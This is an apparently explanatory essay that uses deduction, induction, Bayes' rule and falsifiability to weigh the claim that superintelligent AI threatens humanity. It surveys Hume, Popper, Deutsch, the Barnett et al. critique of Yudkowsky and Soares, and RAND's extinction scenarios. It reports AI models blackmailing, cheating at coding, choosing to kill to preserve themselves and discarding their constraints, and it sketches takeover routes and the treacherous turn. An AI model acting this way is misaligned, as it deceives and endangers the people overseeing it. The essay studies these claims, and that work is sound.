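# Inductive evidence and deductive proof in claims that superintelligent AI threatens humanity

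## Deductive proof, inductive support and the claim at issue

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a future system far more capable than people would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity, while others consider this conjecture. The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called part of what Coxon had said speculative and told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030.

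The threat claim is that a superintelligent AI, if anyone builds one, would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The disaster would happen only if developers build a superintelligence, its goals conflict with ours, and it prevails. The threat claim is that the second and third conditions would probably hold if the first did, while a forecast of disaster by a given date requires all three to hold.

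Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, an 80% chance of having goals that conflict with humanity's if it arrives, and a 90% chance of winning such a conflict soon afterwards. That person accepts the threat claim, since they think superintelligence would be 72% likely to defeat humanity if it arrived, but they put the ten-year risk at only about 14%.

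People who argue about extinction are often arguing about different steps in the argument. In interviews carried by Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, addressed the first step, whether superintelligence will be built. He said it will be unless people deliberately stop it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed the second, whether it would threaten humanity. He said it would, even without hating anyone, if it had a goal that more computers would help it achieve and no concern for keeping the planet habitable.

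The sceptics in the same article mostly disputed the third link. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that assembling a pathogen depends on exact sequence, temperature and order. He added that chemical-weapon blueprints have long been on the open internet, but such weapons have not become widespread because regulators and police control the supply chains. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet; the Stuxnet worm had to enter Iran's on a USB drive. Soares replied that he worries about an AI that doesn't need existing weapons because it could make its own, starting from almost nothing. The sceptics' evidence concerns obstacles that stop known actors, and whether it applies to an AI unlike any of them is a question about induction.

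### What a valid argument delivers

A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. Here is a short one about AI:

1. Every superintelligent AI would have goals that conflict with human survival.
2. Every superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with human survival would prevail over humanity.
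3. Therefore, every superintelligent AI would prevail over humanity.

Nobody can consistently accept the first two lines and deny the third, so the argument is valid. But a valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a valid argument that all toasters are time-travel devices, on the premises that all toasters are gold and all gold things are time-travel devices. Everything in dispute about AI is in lines 1 and 2, and the argument's validity doesn't show that either is true. Refuting line 1 would remove one reason for believing line 3, but it wouldn't show that superintelligence would be safe.

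If a valid argument has premises that are only probable, the doubt about its conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. Someone who is 90% confident of each of lines 1 and 2 must be at least 80% confident of line 3. With ten premises at 90% each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the argument no longer guarantees any minimum confidence in its conclusion. This is why long chains of individually plausible steps deserve suspicion.

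The standard explanation for why the premises cannot also be proved, as a mathematician would prove them, comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he divided the objects of enquiry into relations of ideas and matters of fact. "Three times five is half of thirty" expresses a relation between numbers, and it holds whatever the world contains. "The sun will rise tomorrow" states a matter of fact, and its denial, however unlikely, involves no contradiction. Pure demonstration works by showing that a denial is contradictory, so it cannot prove premises that are matters of fact.

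Hume knew that mathematics is indispensable to physics, and he explained how the two fit together. It is a law of motion that the force of a moving body depends on its mass and its velocity together. Given the law, geometry can settle the right dimensions for every part of a machine. The law itself came from experience, and "all the abstract reasonings in the world" would never have led anyone to it. The same division of labour applies to AI. A mathematician may prove that every agent satisfying some definition will seek resources; whether the system that a company has just trained satisfies the definition is something that people have to find out by looking. Deduction can carry a factual claim from premises to conclusion, but some observation has to put the fact in at the start. (A company that wanted to prove its product could never turn on anyone would run into the same limit.)

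### Kinds of inductive inference

In an inductive inference, the evidence makes the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. This definition is broader than the dictionary sense of inferring a general law from particular instances, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* rejects as outdated and too narrow. Philosophers also disagree about how to distinguish inductive from deductive arguments, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* discusses this difficulty at length. For the claim that superintelligent AI threatens humanity, it is enough to ask whether the premises guarantee the conclusion or only support it.

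The simplest kind of inductive inference is enumeration. Henderson gives its scheme in *The Problem of Induction*, a later entry under the same title: all observed instances of A have been B, so the next instance of A will be B. Auditors who coax forbidden instructions out of all forty chatbots they examine will expect to succeed with the forty-first.

When we reason by analogy, we infer that what is true of one sort of thing may also be true of another that resembles it. For example, people have displaced many less intelligent animals, so a superintelligence might displace people. The strength of such an argument depends on whether the two cases share the features that produced the effect. Surface likeness can mislead, as Hume illustrated with eggs, which look alike but which nobody expects to all taste the same.

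Extrapolation is reasoning from observed cases to cases outside the observed range. If a spring stretches one centimetre per kilogram under weights of one to five kilograms, you can easily predict that it will stretch four and a half centimetres under four and a half kilograms. Predicting that it will stretch fifty centimetres under fifty kilograms is extrapolation, and the spring may well straighten permanently instead.

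Inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, is reasoning from evidence to whatever would best account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim and Harry, who have fallen out and are then seen jogging together. The best explanation is that they are friends again. Many philosophers count this as a third type of reasoning beside deduction and induction, but it is inductive in the broad sense because its conclusion can be false even when the evidence is true. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints", as Scripps News reported. A lasting goal at odds with the developers' wishes could explain this, but so could a quirk of training with no goal behind it, and the disclosure alone is not enough to determine which explanation is better.

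### Hume's problem, Russell's chicken and "grue"

All these inferences rely on an assumption that the evidence doesn't contain, which is that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this the Uniformity Principle. Bread has nourished me so far, but I need the principle to conclude that the next loaf will too. Hume argued that nobody can justify it. A deductive proof would have to show that denying the principle is contradictory, but we can imagine without contradiction something that falls like snow and feels like fire. An argument from experience would be circular, because every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

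Philosophers have responded to the problem of induction in many ways. One approach that Henderson describes concedes that the next loaf might poison me and seeks an a priori argument, one that makes no appeal to observation, only for the conclusion that it is *likely* to nourish. Others accept that the problem has no solution. Either way, the lack of deductive proof doesn't settle how credible the threat claim is, because the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow and a bad horoscope both lack it too. The claim has to be judged on its particular evidence.

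Bertrand Russell gave the best-known warning about enumeration in *On Induction*, a chapter of his *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. The chicken had many accurate observations but did not know why the man was feeding it. Russell concluded that probability is all we ought to seek, and that a probability is always relative to the data. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less sure if they also know that colour varies a great deal within animal species.

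Russell's remedy was to look for the law that explains the regularity. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" has exceptions, such as balloons, but the laws of motion and gravitation explain both why a stone falls and why a balloon rises. Those laws also have far more evidence behind them than any single regularity they cover. The chicken example is a problem for both sides of the AI dispute. "No AI has wiped anyone out so far" and "AI has improved every year, so it will go on to superintelligence" both rely only on a count of past instances.

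The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out. Let *t* be some future time. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined to date has been green, and therefore also grue. Enumeration thus gives equal support to two conflicting predictions about the first emerald examined after *t*, that it will be green and that it will be grue, which means blue. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't rule the word out, because a speaker whose language started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

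Goodman's own solution was that we favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have often projected it on to new cases in the past. His lesson is that observations alone do not determine which description we should project. "AI systems comply with their developers" and "AI systems comply while they are too weak to resist" (the pattern that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn) may fit the same test records exactly. Anyone who projects one rather than the other needs a reason from outside those records.

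### Bayes' rule

How much should a given piece of evidence change a belief? Bayes' rule answers with a multiplication. Write the odds on a hypothesis as the probability that it is true against the probability that it is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

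Suppose a tester starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a model has a hidden goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes. The model then lies in a test. The tester estimates that 60% of models with such a goal would lie there, and 20% of models without one, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The new odds are 3 to 4, or about 43%. The same result follows from counting cases. Among 100 such models, 20 have the goal and 12 of those lie, while 80 lack it and 16 of those lie, so 12 of the 28 models that lie have the hidden goal.

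The evidence here more than doubles the probability of the hypothesis but still leaves it less likely than not. A colleague who accepted the ratio of 3 but started at 1 to 99 would end at about 3%, and both calculations would be correct. A second lie, if it were independent and equally strong evidence, would take the first tester to 9 to 4, or 69%. If it merely repeated the quirk that produced the first lie, it should barely change anyone's estimate.

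The rule also explains the problem with grue. Before *t*, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both lead us to expect that every emerald we observe will be green. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and no number of these observations changes the odds. If we think the green hypothesis is more likely, we already thought so before observing any emeralds.

### Three senses of "distant"

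Critics of the threat claim often object that it concerns something remote from present evidence. The event may be remote in time, meaning years away. The system may also be remote in capability, if it does what tested systems do but far better. It may be remote in kind if its construction or situation is different, for example if it designs its own successors or could overpower the people who oversee it.

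Long-range inductive predictions are less reliable because conditions change over time, but the passage of time itself matters little. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the same bodies will be moving under the same laws. Russell observed that Hume's problem isn't essentially about the future, since geologists face it when they reason about a past that nobody saw. Present evidence would therefore be a better guide to a chatbot in 2060 that was much like today's than to a superintelligence that arrived next spring, because the superintelligence would be far outside anything that anyone has tested.

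Distance from the observed range weakens an inductive inference because hypotheses that agree inside the range can disagree beyond it. For the spring, "it stretches a centimetre per kilogram" and "it stretches a centimetre per kilogram until the metal gives" make identical predictions up to five kilograms, so the measurements support both equally (a likelihood ratio of 1). The prediction at fifty kilograms depends on which hypothesis is true, and more readings at three kilograms won't help decide. A metallurgist might be able to help, because she knows something about steel that holds at both loads.

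In the dispute over the third link, supply-chain controls have held against human beings, but Soares has in mind an adversary more capable than any human and possibly different in kind. The controls' record therefore tells us less about that adversary than Xing would like. It doesn't follow that the adversary would win, since nobody has seen one defeat such controls either. Xing's other point applies better to a superintelligence. The temperature and sequence that a pathogen needs are matters of chemistry, which would constrain a superintelligence as it constrains a graduate student, though the superintelligence might be far better at finding conditions that work.

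## The objection that the claim is neither proved nor testable

Nobody can observe a superintelligence before somebody builds one, and critics think that defenders of the threat claim take this difficulty far too lightly. Critics say that the defenders have no proof of disaster from accepted facts, and no quantitative model whose assumptions an outsider could inspect and change. Defenders seldom name an observation that would make them give up the claim, and when a critic shows that one route to extinction wouldn't work, they answer that a superintelligence would find another. Some of them nevertheless want governments to halt an industry. The objection is strong partly because a critic can make it without believing that AI is safe.

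The objection combines four complaints: that the claim has no proof, that it has no formal model, that no observation could refute it, and that every scenario for it rests on untestable assumptions. These complaints require very different answers, since a good answer to the demand for proof does not meet the demand for a test.

### Proofs and models

Hume explained that no matter of fact can be proved, so demanding proof would disqualify the claim that smoking causes lung cancer as well as the claim that a superintelligence would be harmless. Few professional critics explicitly demand proof, but it is easy to do so unintentionally. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried, Heidy Khlaaf said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and explained this as being able to "prove or disprove them". Scientists can often disprove a claim about a matter of fact, but they cannot prove one.

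Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked for a model of how AI would end the world. On the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023, he said that people who feared COVID-19 or climate change had models, which anyone could examine and compare with data, even if they disliked them. He had looked for a similar model for AI and found none, despite about twenty years of discussion.

The threat claim lacks the kind of model used to forecast epidemics. In the simplest epidemic model, the outcome depends on how many people each patient infects. If the number is two, one case leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round of infection; if it is 0.9, the outbreak dies out. Someone who doubts the forecast can dispute that number, and the next month's hospital admissions will help show who was right. To build a similar model for the threat claim, its defenders would have to specify what represents an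 AI's goals, what counts as a conflict with human goals, and how an advantage in intelligence becomes an advantage in power. Trying to specify these things would expose a good deal of vagueness in the claim.

A model is a deduction from assumptions, so it can't replace evidence for them. In the spring of 2020, epidemiologists' models produced very different death tolls because they used different assumptions. People can also reasonably believe a theory before it has been expressed in equations. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 without a mathematical model of natural selection, and biologists worked one out only in the twentieth century. Vojtech Kovarik and colleagues have argued that a model rich enough to test the argument for extinction may be too complicated to analyse. The lack of a model is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities of disaster, but a much weaker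 reason to think that disaster is improbable.

### What Popper asked for

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, called the fear of extinction unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that they were entering a danger zone. He complained that believers mostly reply that nobody can prove extinction won't happen. Khlaaf said in September 2026 that science requires falsifiability precisely to keep its claims from becoming like religious arguments.

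Both of them were drawing on Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). Suppose a theory entails that starlight will bend by a certain angle as it passes the sun. If astronomers measure a different angle, they can deduce that the theory, or something they assumed in applying it, is false. If they measure the predicted angle, they can't deduce that the theory is true, because another theory may predict the same angle. Since observation can refute a universal theory but can never prove one, Popper required scientific theories to be refutable rather than proven, meaning that they must rule out something we could observe.

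Popper's favourite contrast was with the psychology of Alfred Adler. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life trying to save it, an Adlerian could trace both acts to feelings of inferiority. The murderer needed to show himself that he dared commit a crime, and the rescuer that he dared attempt a rescue. Neither act would have counted as evidence against the theory. Popper didn't conclude that such theories are false or meaningless. Atomism, for example, was untestable speculation for some two thousand years, and its central idea was right.

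The threat claim meets this standard better than its critics say. It implies that people are very unlikely to live alongside superintelligences for centuries and stay in charge. A claim about what would probably happen can't rule out that outcome completely, but a single observation could still be strong evidence against the threat claim. If a pessimist puts the chance of disaster at 95% and an optimist puts it at 5%, a harmless first superintelligence is nineteen times as probable on the optimist's view.

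Nobody can run this test safely, and if the optimist is wrong, there may be nobody left to record the result. To be useful, Andreessen's question should therefore be about consequences that people could check beforehand, in weaker systems.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection in the most detail, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they treat as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom.

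Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training methods will give AIs preferences very unlike ours, and that once these AIs are stronger than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training with natural selection. Someone who knew only that evolution favours survival and reproduction would never have guessed that it would produce creatures who enjoy ice cream.

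Barnett and colleagues want a theory whose predictions about existing AI systems give some reason to trust it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand that anyone produce a hostile superintelligence. But they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligences and none about their predecessors.

Barnett and colleagues then examine the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer in an online appendix. It includes blackmail by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model; several models that chose, in a hypothetical scenario, to kill a person to preserve themselves; another Claude model that regularly cheated at coding; and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and hate, that every example fits "human drives" better, and that such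 episodes are rare. They also set aside the bizarre replies that contrived prompts can draw out of a model, because we have no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate on such inputs.

We would expect a system that learned from human writing to misbehave in recognisably human ways whatever its underlying drives, so the listed misbehaviour is about as likely under either hypothesis and is weak evidence for both. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's use of the list, but Barnett and colleagues overreach when they cite it as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

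Barnett and colleagues' larger objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares explain facts only after they are known. The pair were writing about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, long before today's language models existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, the pair did not predict those models or how easily developers would get them to act in a friendly way, but now say their theory was compatible with all of this and discount the friendliness as a product of training.

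Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI model, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think raising a child is a closer parallel. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral, you can predict with some confidence that the child will think so too.

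Finally, Barnett and colleagues dispute the idea that engineers get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI could kill us if it tried, and that the ideas have to work after that point. Barnett and colleagues expect a long, gradual transition instead. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but can't take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice and correct faults, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They conclude that the book has more in common with theology than with science, because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about idealised beings that nobody can examine.

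Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared again on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers replied. One wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical because there is good reason to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. If a person can already devise a strategy for deceiving an AI's trainers, the reader argued, we have enough reason to worry that a superhuman model might do so. The same reader complained that critics dismiss experiments that do produce such behaviour as toy set-ups. The complaint is reasonable, and arguments do count as support. But an argument that the behaviour will appear only later also implies that nobody can check it now, so it needs unusually secure premises.

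Another reader, responding to the point about the genome, argued that trainers do reach every parameter, but through a simple loss function (the formula that scores a model's output) and a standard update rule, which together would easily fit into DNA. This objection is fair, because being able to change every parameter gives fine control only to someone who knows what each one should be, and developers don't know that.

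A reply that matters more for the threat claim is that the danger doesn't depend on AI having alien preferences. The reader who made it expected a single superintelligent human to be very dangerous too, since that person would want things the rest of us don't. If so, AI could be very dangerous even if Barnett and colleagues are right that its drives are human. Someone else objected that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That is true, but it only affects whether their book succeeds.

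On the long slope, one reader cited our own genus, which was for a time more intelligent than other animals without dominating them, until *Homo sapiens* came to dominate them rather suddenly. Gradual gains in capability can end in a sudden gain in power. Still, Barnett and colleagues have described a period that people can look for, in which AIs resist control with partial success and developers either do or don't learn to correct them.

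### RAND's search for a scenario

The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, as saying that extinction forecasts look like quantitative estimates from experts but are "better understood as prophecies". He added that every one of them depends on critical assumptions about how events would lead to human extinction, and that nobody can test those assumptions.

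Vermeer (2025) recounts in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he looked for a convincing scenario with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They ignored whether an AI would try to kill us and asked only whether it could succeed. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

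The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists, from the full report, three ways the RAND team considered that AI might bring about a nuclear war: a government might give an AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people authorized to launch, or it might seize control of the weapons. Billions might die, but the team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

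Vermeer's team found pathogens more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and even one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. A few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread it round the world quickly. The AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

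Of the scenarios in RAND's report, the climate one most challenged its hypothesis. Ordinary warming, however fast, would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The report calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledges that AI's role in it is unclear.

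The team concluded that in all three cases an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the means to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks it plausible that developers will create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but that the idea is not absurd. The Los Angeles Times column says RAND's researchers think the threats probably should be ruled out, which goes beyond what they found.

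The study also partly answers Vermeer's own complaint. No number of failed searches can refute the claim that some route to extinction exists, but a single good example would refute the claim that no route exists. RAND's team tested the second claim, and the greenhouse gas scenario came close to refuting it. The word "conclusively" made the hypothesis somewhat harder to refute, since a determined sceptic can always ask for a more conclusive scenario.

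In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to confine itself to three methods, and that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. After German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in this way could kill everyone later, by any means and at any pace. The Dutch example is slightly weaker than it looks, because a German army was already fighting its way across the country. The objection is still sound, because the threat claim covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and RAND's team didn't study disempowerment.

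The Observatory also concedes that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. Vermeer says nearly the same about extinction forecasts. One reader of the Observatory's reply asked for a concrete strategy, arguing that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools.

Soares thinks that such requests miss the point, since a superintelligence would come up with methods humans can't imagine. A beginner at chess can't say how a grandmaster will beat him, but would be foolish to bet on himself. However, we expect the grandmaster to win because grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners, and there is no such record for superintelligences and human societies. In the CNN report, Eric Xing called appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", acceptable in conversation but not as a basis for legislation, which needs a chain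 of physical evidence. He is right that Soares's answer makes the claim harder to test, but it doesn't make the claim less probable, because an outcome that could come about in many ways is at least as likely as the most likely of those ways.

### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch uses the word "prophecy" more precisely than Vermeer does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he reserves "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and uses "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can yet know. The main example is future knowledge, because, as Popper had argued, if we could predict the content of a discovery, we would already have made it. Any forecast that depends on ideas nobody has had yet is therefore prophecy, even if an expert makes it.

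Deutsch is a critical rationalist, following Popper, and rejects induction altogether. On this view, observations never show that a theory is true or even make it more probable. People guess at explanations and then criticise them, and an experiment is one form of criticism. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch illustrated this with the story of Russell's chicken. A chicken whose ration increases may infer that the farmer is growing kinder or that he is fattening it for slaughter. The observations are the same either way, so the chicken's prediction must come from its explanation of them. For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary because every detail helps account for what is being explained.

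Brett Hall, an Australian writer and podcaster who explains Deutsch's ideas, has used them to criticize Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Hall argues that a superintelligence would act on knowledge that it would create and we lack, so any forecast of its conduct is prophecy, even if the forecast is given a probability. Deutsch sees a further reason not to worry, because he holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, which people can extend with computers.

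The argument from unforeseeable knowledge counts equally against anyone who claims to know how a superintelligence would win and against anyone who says that people will invent a defence in time. If observations never raise a theory's probability, years of good behaviour by chatbots can't make it more probable that later systems will be safe. Consistent critical rationalists have to set aside both the comforting and the alarming evidence, and compare explanations.

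Deutsch's own explanation is less reassuring than it may seem. A mind that had no better ideas than ours but ran a thousand times faster would do almost three years of thinking in a day, and people have conquered each other with much smaller advantages.

Critical rationalism also has a well-known difficulty with practical decisions. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why, if past tests are no evidence of future performance, we should trust a bridge designed with a well-tested theory more than one designed with an untested theory. Popper replied that relying on the best-tested theory is the most rational course available. Many philosophers think this reply still relies on induction. We can follow Deutsch's advice about explanations without settling that question, and his advice is close to Russell's remedy of looking for the law behind a regularity.

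### Which links have testable consequences

The demand for testable consequences is the strongest of the four complaints, and the answer differs for each step in the argument. The forecast that someone will build a superintelligence can be shown false only if it includes a date. Thomas Larsen's version, that it will happen unless people deliberately stop it, is hard to test because people will argue about whether each delay was deliberate. But the claim that superintelligence threatens humanity doesn't depend on this forecast.

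The link about conflicting goals has the most consequences that researchers can check today. It relies on the idea that trainers often get something other than what they meant to reward, and computer scientists were seeing this long before chatbots. One of the readers who replied to Barnett and colleagues recalled a paper of 1998 on a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded the learning program for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles. (The reader's purpose was to deny Yudkowsky credit for foreseeing such failures. Whoever deserves the credit, the failures are evidence.)

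Evidence could also count against this link in the argument, the claim that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours. Suppose developers found a training method that gave systems the intended goals every time, and it kept working as the systems became much more capable. That would seriously weaken the claim, unless its defenders replied that the method had worked only on systems too weak to rebel. No early test could refute the claim if its defenders say in advance that weak systems will behave well and strong ones won't. They would make it testable by predicting instead that deception will become more common as capability grows, even while developers train against it.

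Researchers can test only parts of the claim that a superintelligence would prevail. The yields of warheads and the warming power of gases are ordinary physical quantities, and RAND's four requirements are abilities that observers can watch for. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios says AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure progress in each of these abilities, which partly answers Andreessen's question about the danger zone.

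Nobody can stage the contest between humanity and a superintelligent AI. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made forecasters accountable by having them fix an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the outcome. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that this method doesn't work for the death of all humans, though we can observe smaller losses from AI. A system might have every ability on the list and still lose, or lack one of them and find another way to win. So even after every test that anyone could safely run, the last step to the threat claim would be an extrapolation.

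### Who bears the burden of proof

Critics often say that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim, but both sides of this dispute make claims. "Superintelligence would probably be safe" is a claim about the world, so it needs supporting reasons beyond any lack of proof that superintelligence would be dangerous.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely because "we are clueless". In the same passage, she says the lower forecasts are probably closer to the truth. Both statements may be right, but being clueless is not a reason to favour the lower forecasts, so that preference needs separate support.

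The burden of proof looks different when the question is whether to restrict what people may do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor insist that governments owe their citizens a justification for restricting them. Vermeer's related objection to a precautionary shutdown is that it would give up benefits people care about a great deal to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would have governments invest in safety research, reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and watch for pandemics, all of which would be worth doing even if AI never threatened anyone.

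Yet in other dangerous industries the burden falls on the maker. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine, and patients don't have to prove that it would kill them. Khlaaf herself pointed out in the CNN report that engineers build nuclear facilities to a "rigorous and regulated" standard. By that precedent, a company that set out to build a superintelligence would have to give the public evidence that it was safe, and a government that wanted to forbid it would have to give the company evidence that it was dangerous. Neither could reasonably demand proof from the other. Drug companies meet their obligation with clinical trials, which don't prove that the next patient will be unharmed.

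## What theorems and step-by-step arguments establish about superintelligent AI

People who hold the threat claim can't run a trial on a superintelligence, so most of them begin by trying to derive what one would do from general premises about agents and goals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave this argument its standard form, which rests on two theses.

The orthogonality thesis is that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to make paperclips, and its intelligence would give it no reason to stop. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom lists these means as staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*,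 a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares these agents to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources for the calculation and to remove anyone who might threaten it. People might threaten it, and they are also made of matter it could use.

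Orthogonality is a thesis about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which goals developers will actually produce, much as "a car can be any colour" leaves open the colour of the next car. Bostrom was careful about this, and claimed only to see "the outlines of an argument" for expecting catastrophe by default. Concluding that superintelligent AI threatens humanity requires a further premise about what training does.

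### Yudkowsky and Soares on training and evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares supply that premise. In their view, engineers grow a modern AI rather than design it, adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well without knowing how those numbers produce the behaviour. They argue that training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks will give it something like wants, because a system that keeps steering towards a result succeeds more often than one that doesn't. Those wants, they say, will be only loosely related to what the engineers rewarded. Almost any set of wants is easier to satisfy with more matter and energy, so they expect our deaths to be a side effect.

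Their comparison with evolution supports the step from what engineers reward to what the AI wants. Natural selection favoured a liking for sweet food because such food contained calories. The difference between sweetness and calories hardly mattered until people became clever enough to make calorie-free sweeteners.

This counterexample conclusively refutes the claim that selecting hard for something always produces a mind that wants it. It is much weaker as evidence of what usually happens, since we have only one case of evolution producing a species as intelligent as ours.

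The main criticism is that training differs from natural selection in the respect that matters. Barnett and his co-authors stressed the difference in mechanism, but the two also differ in purpose. Developers examine their models and retrain them to correct unwanted behaviour, whereas evolution had no such way to correct the human taste for sugar. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison. Breeders wanted tame animals and mostly got them, though they also unintentionally produced some breeds that struggle to breathe. However, breeders have never had to deal with dogs more intelligent than themselves, as developers of superintelligent AI would.

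The comparison shows that trained goals can differ from intended ones, but not how often they will, by how much, or whether developers would notice in time. These are empirical questions about trained systems, and observations of power-seeking in present models are more direct evidence on them than the history of our species.

### The power-seeking theorem

The step from wants to conflict depends on the phrase "almost any", a claim about proportions that a mathematician might therefore prove. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting over time. Each process has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions,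 and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time.

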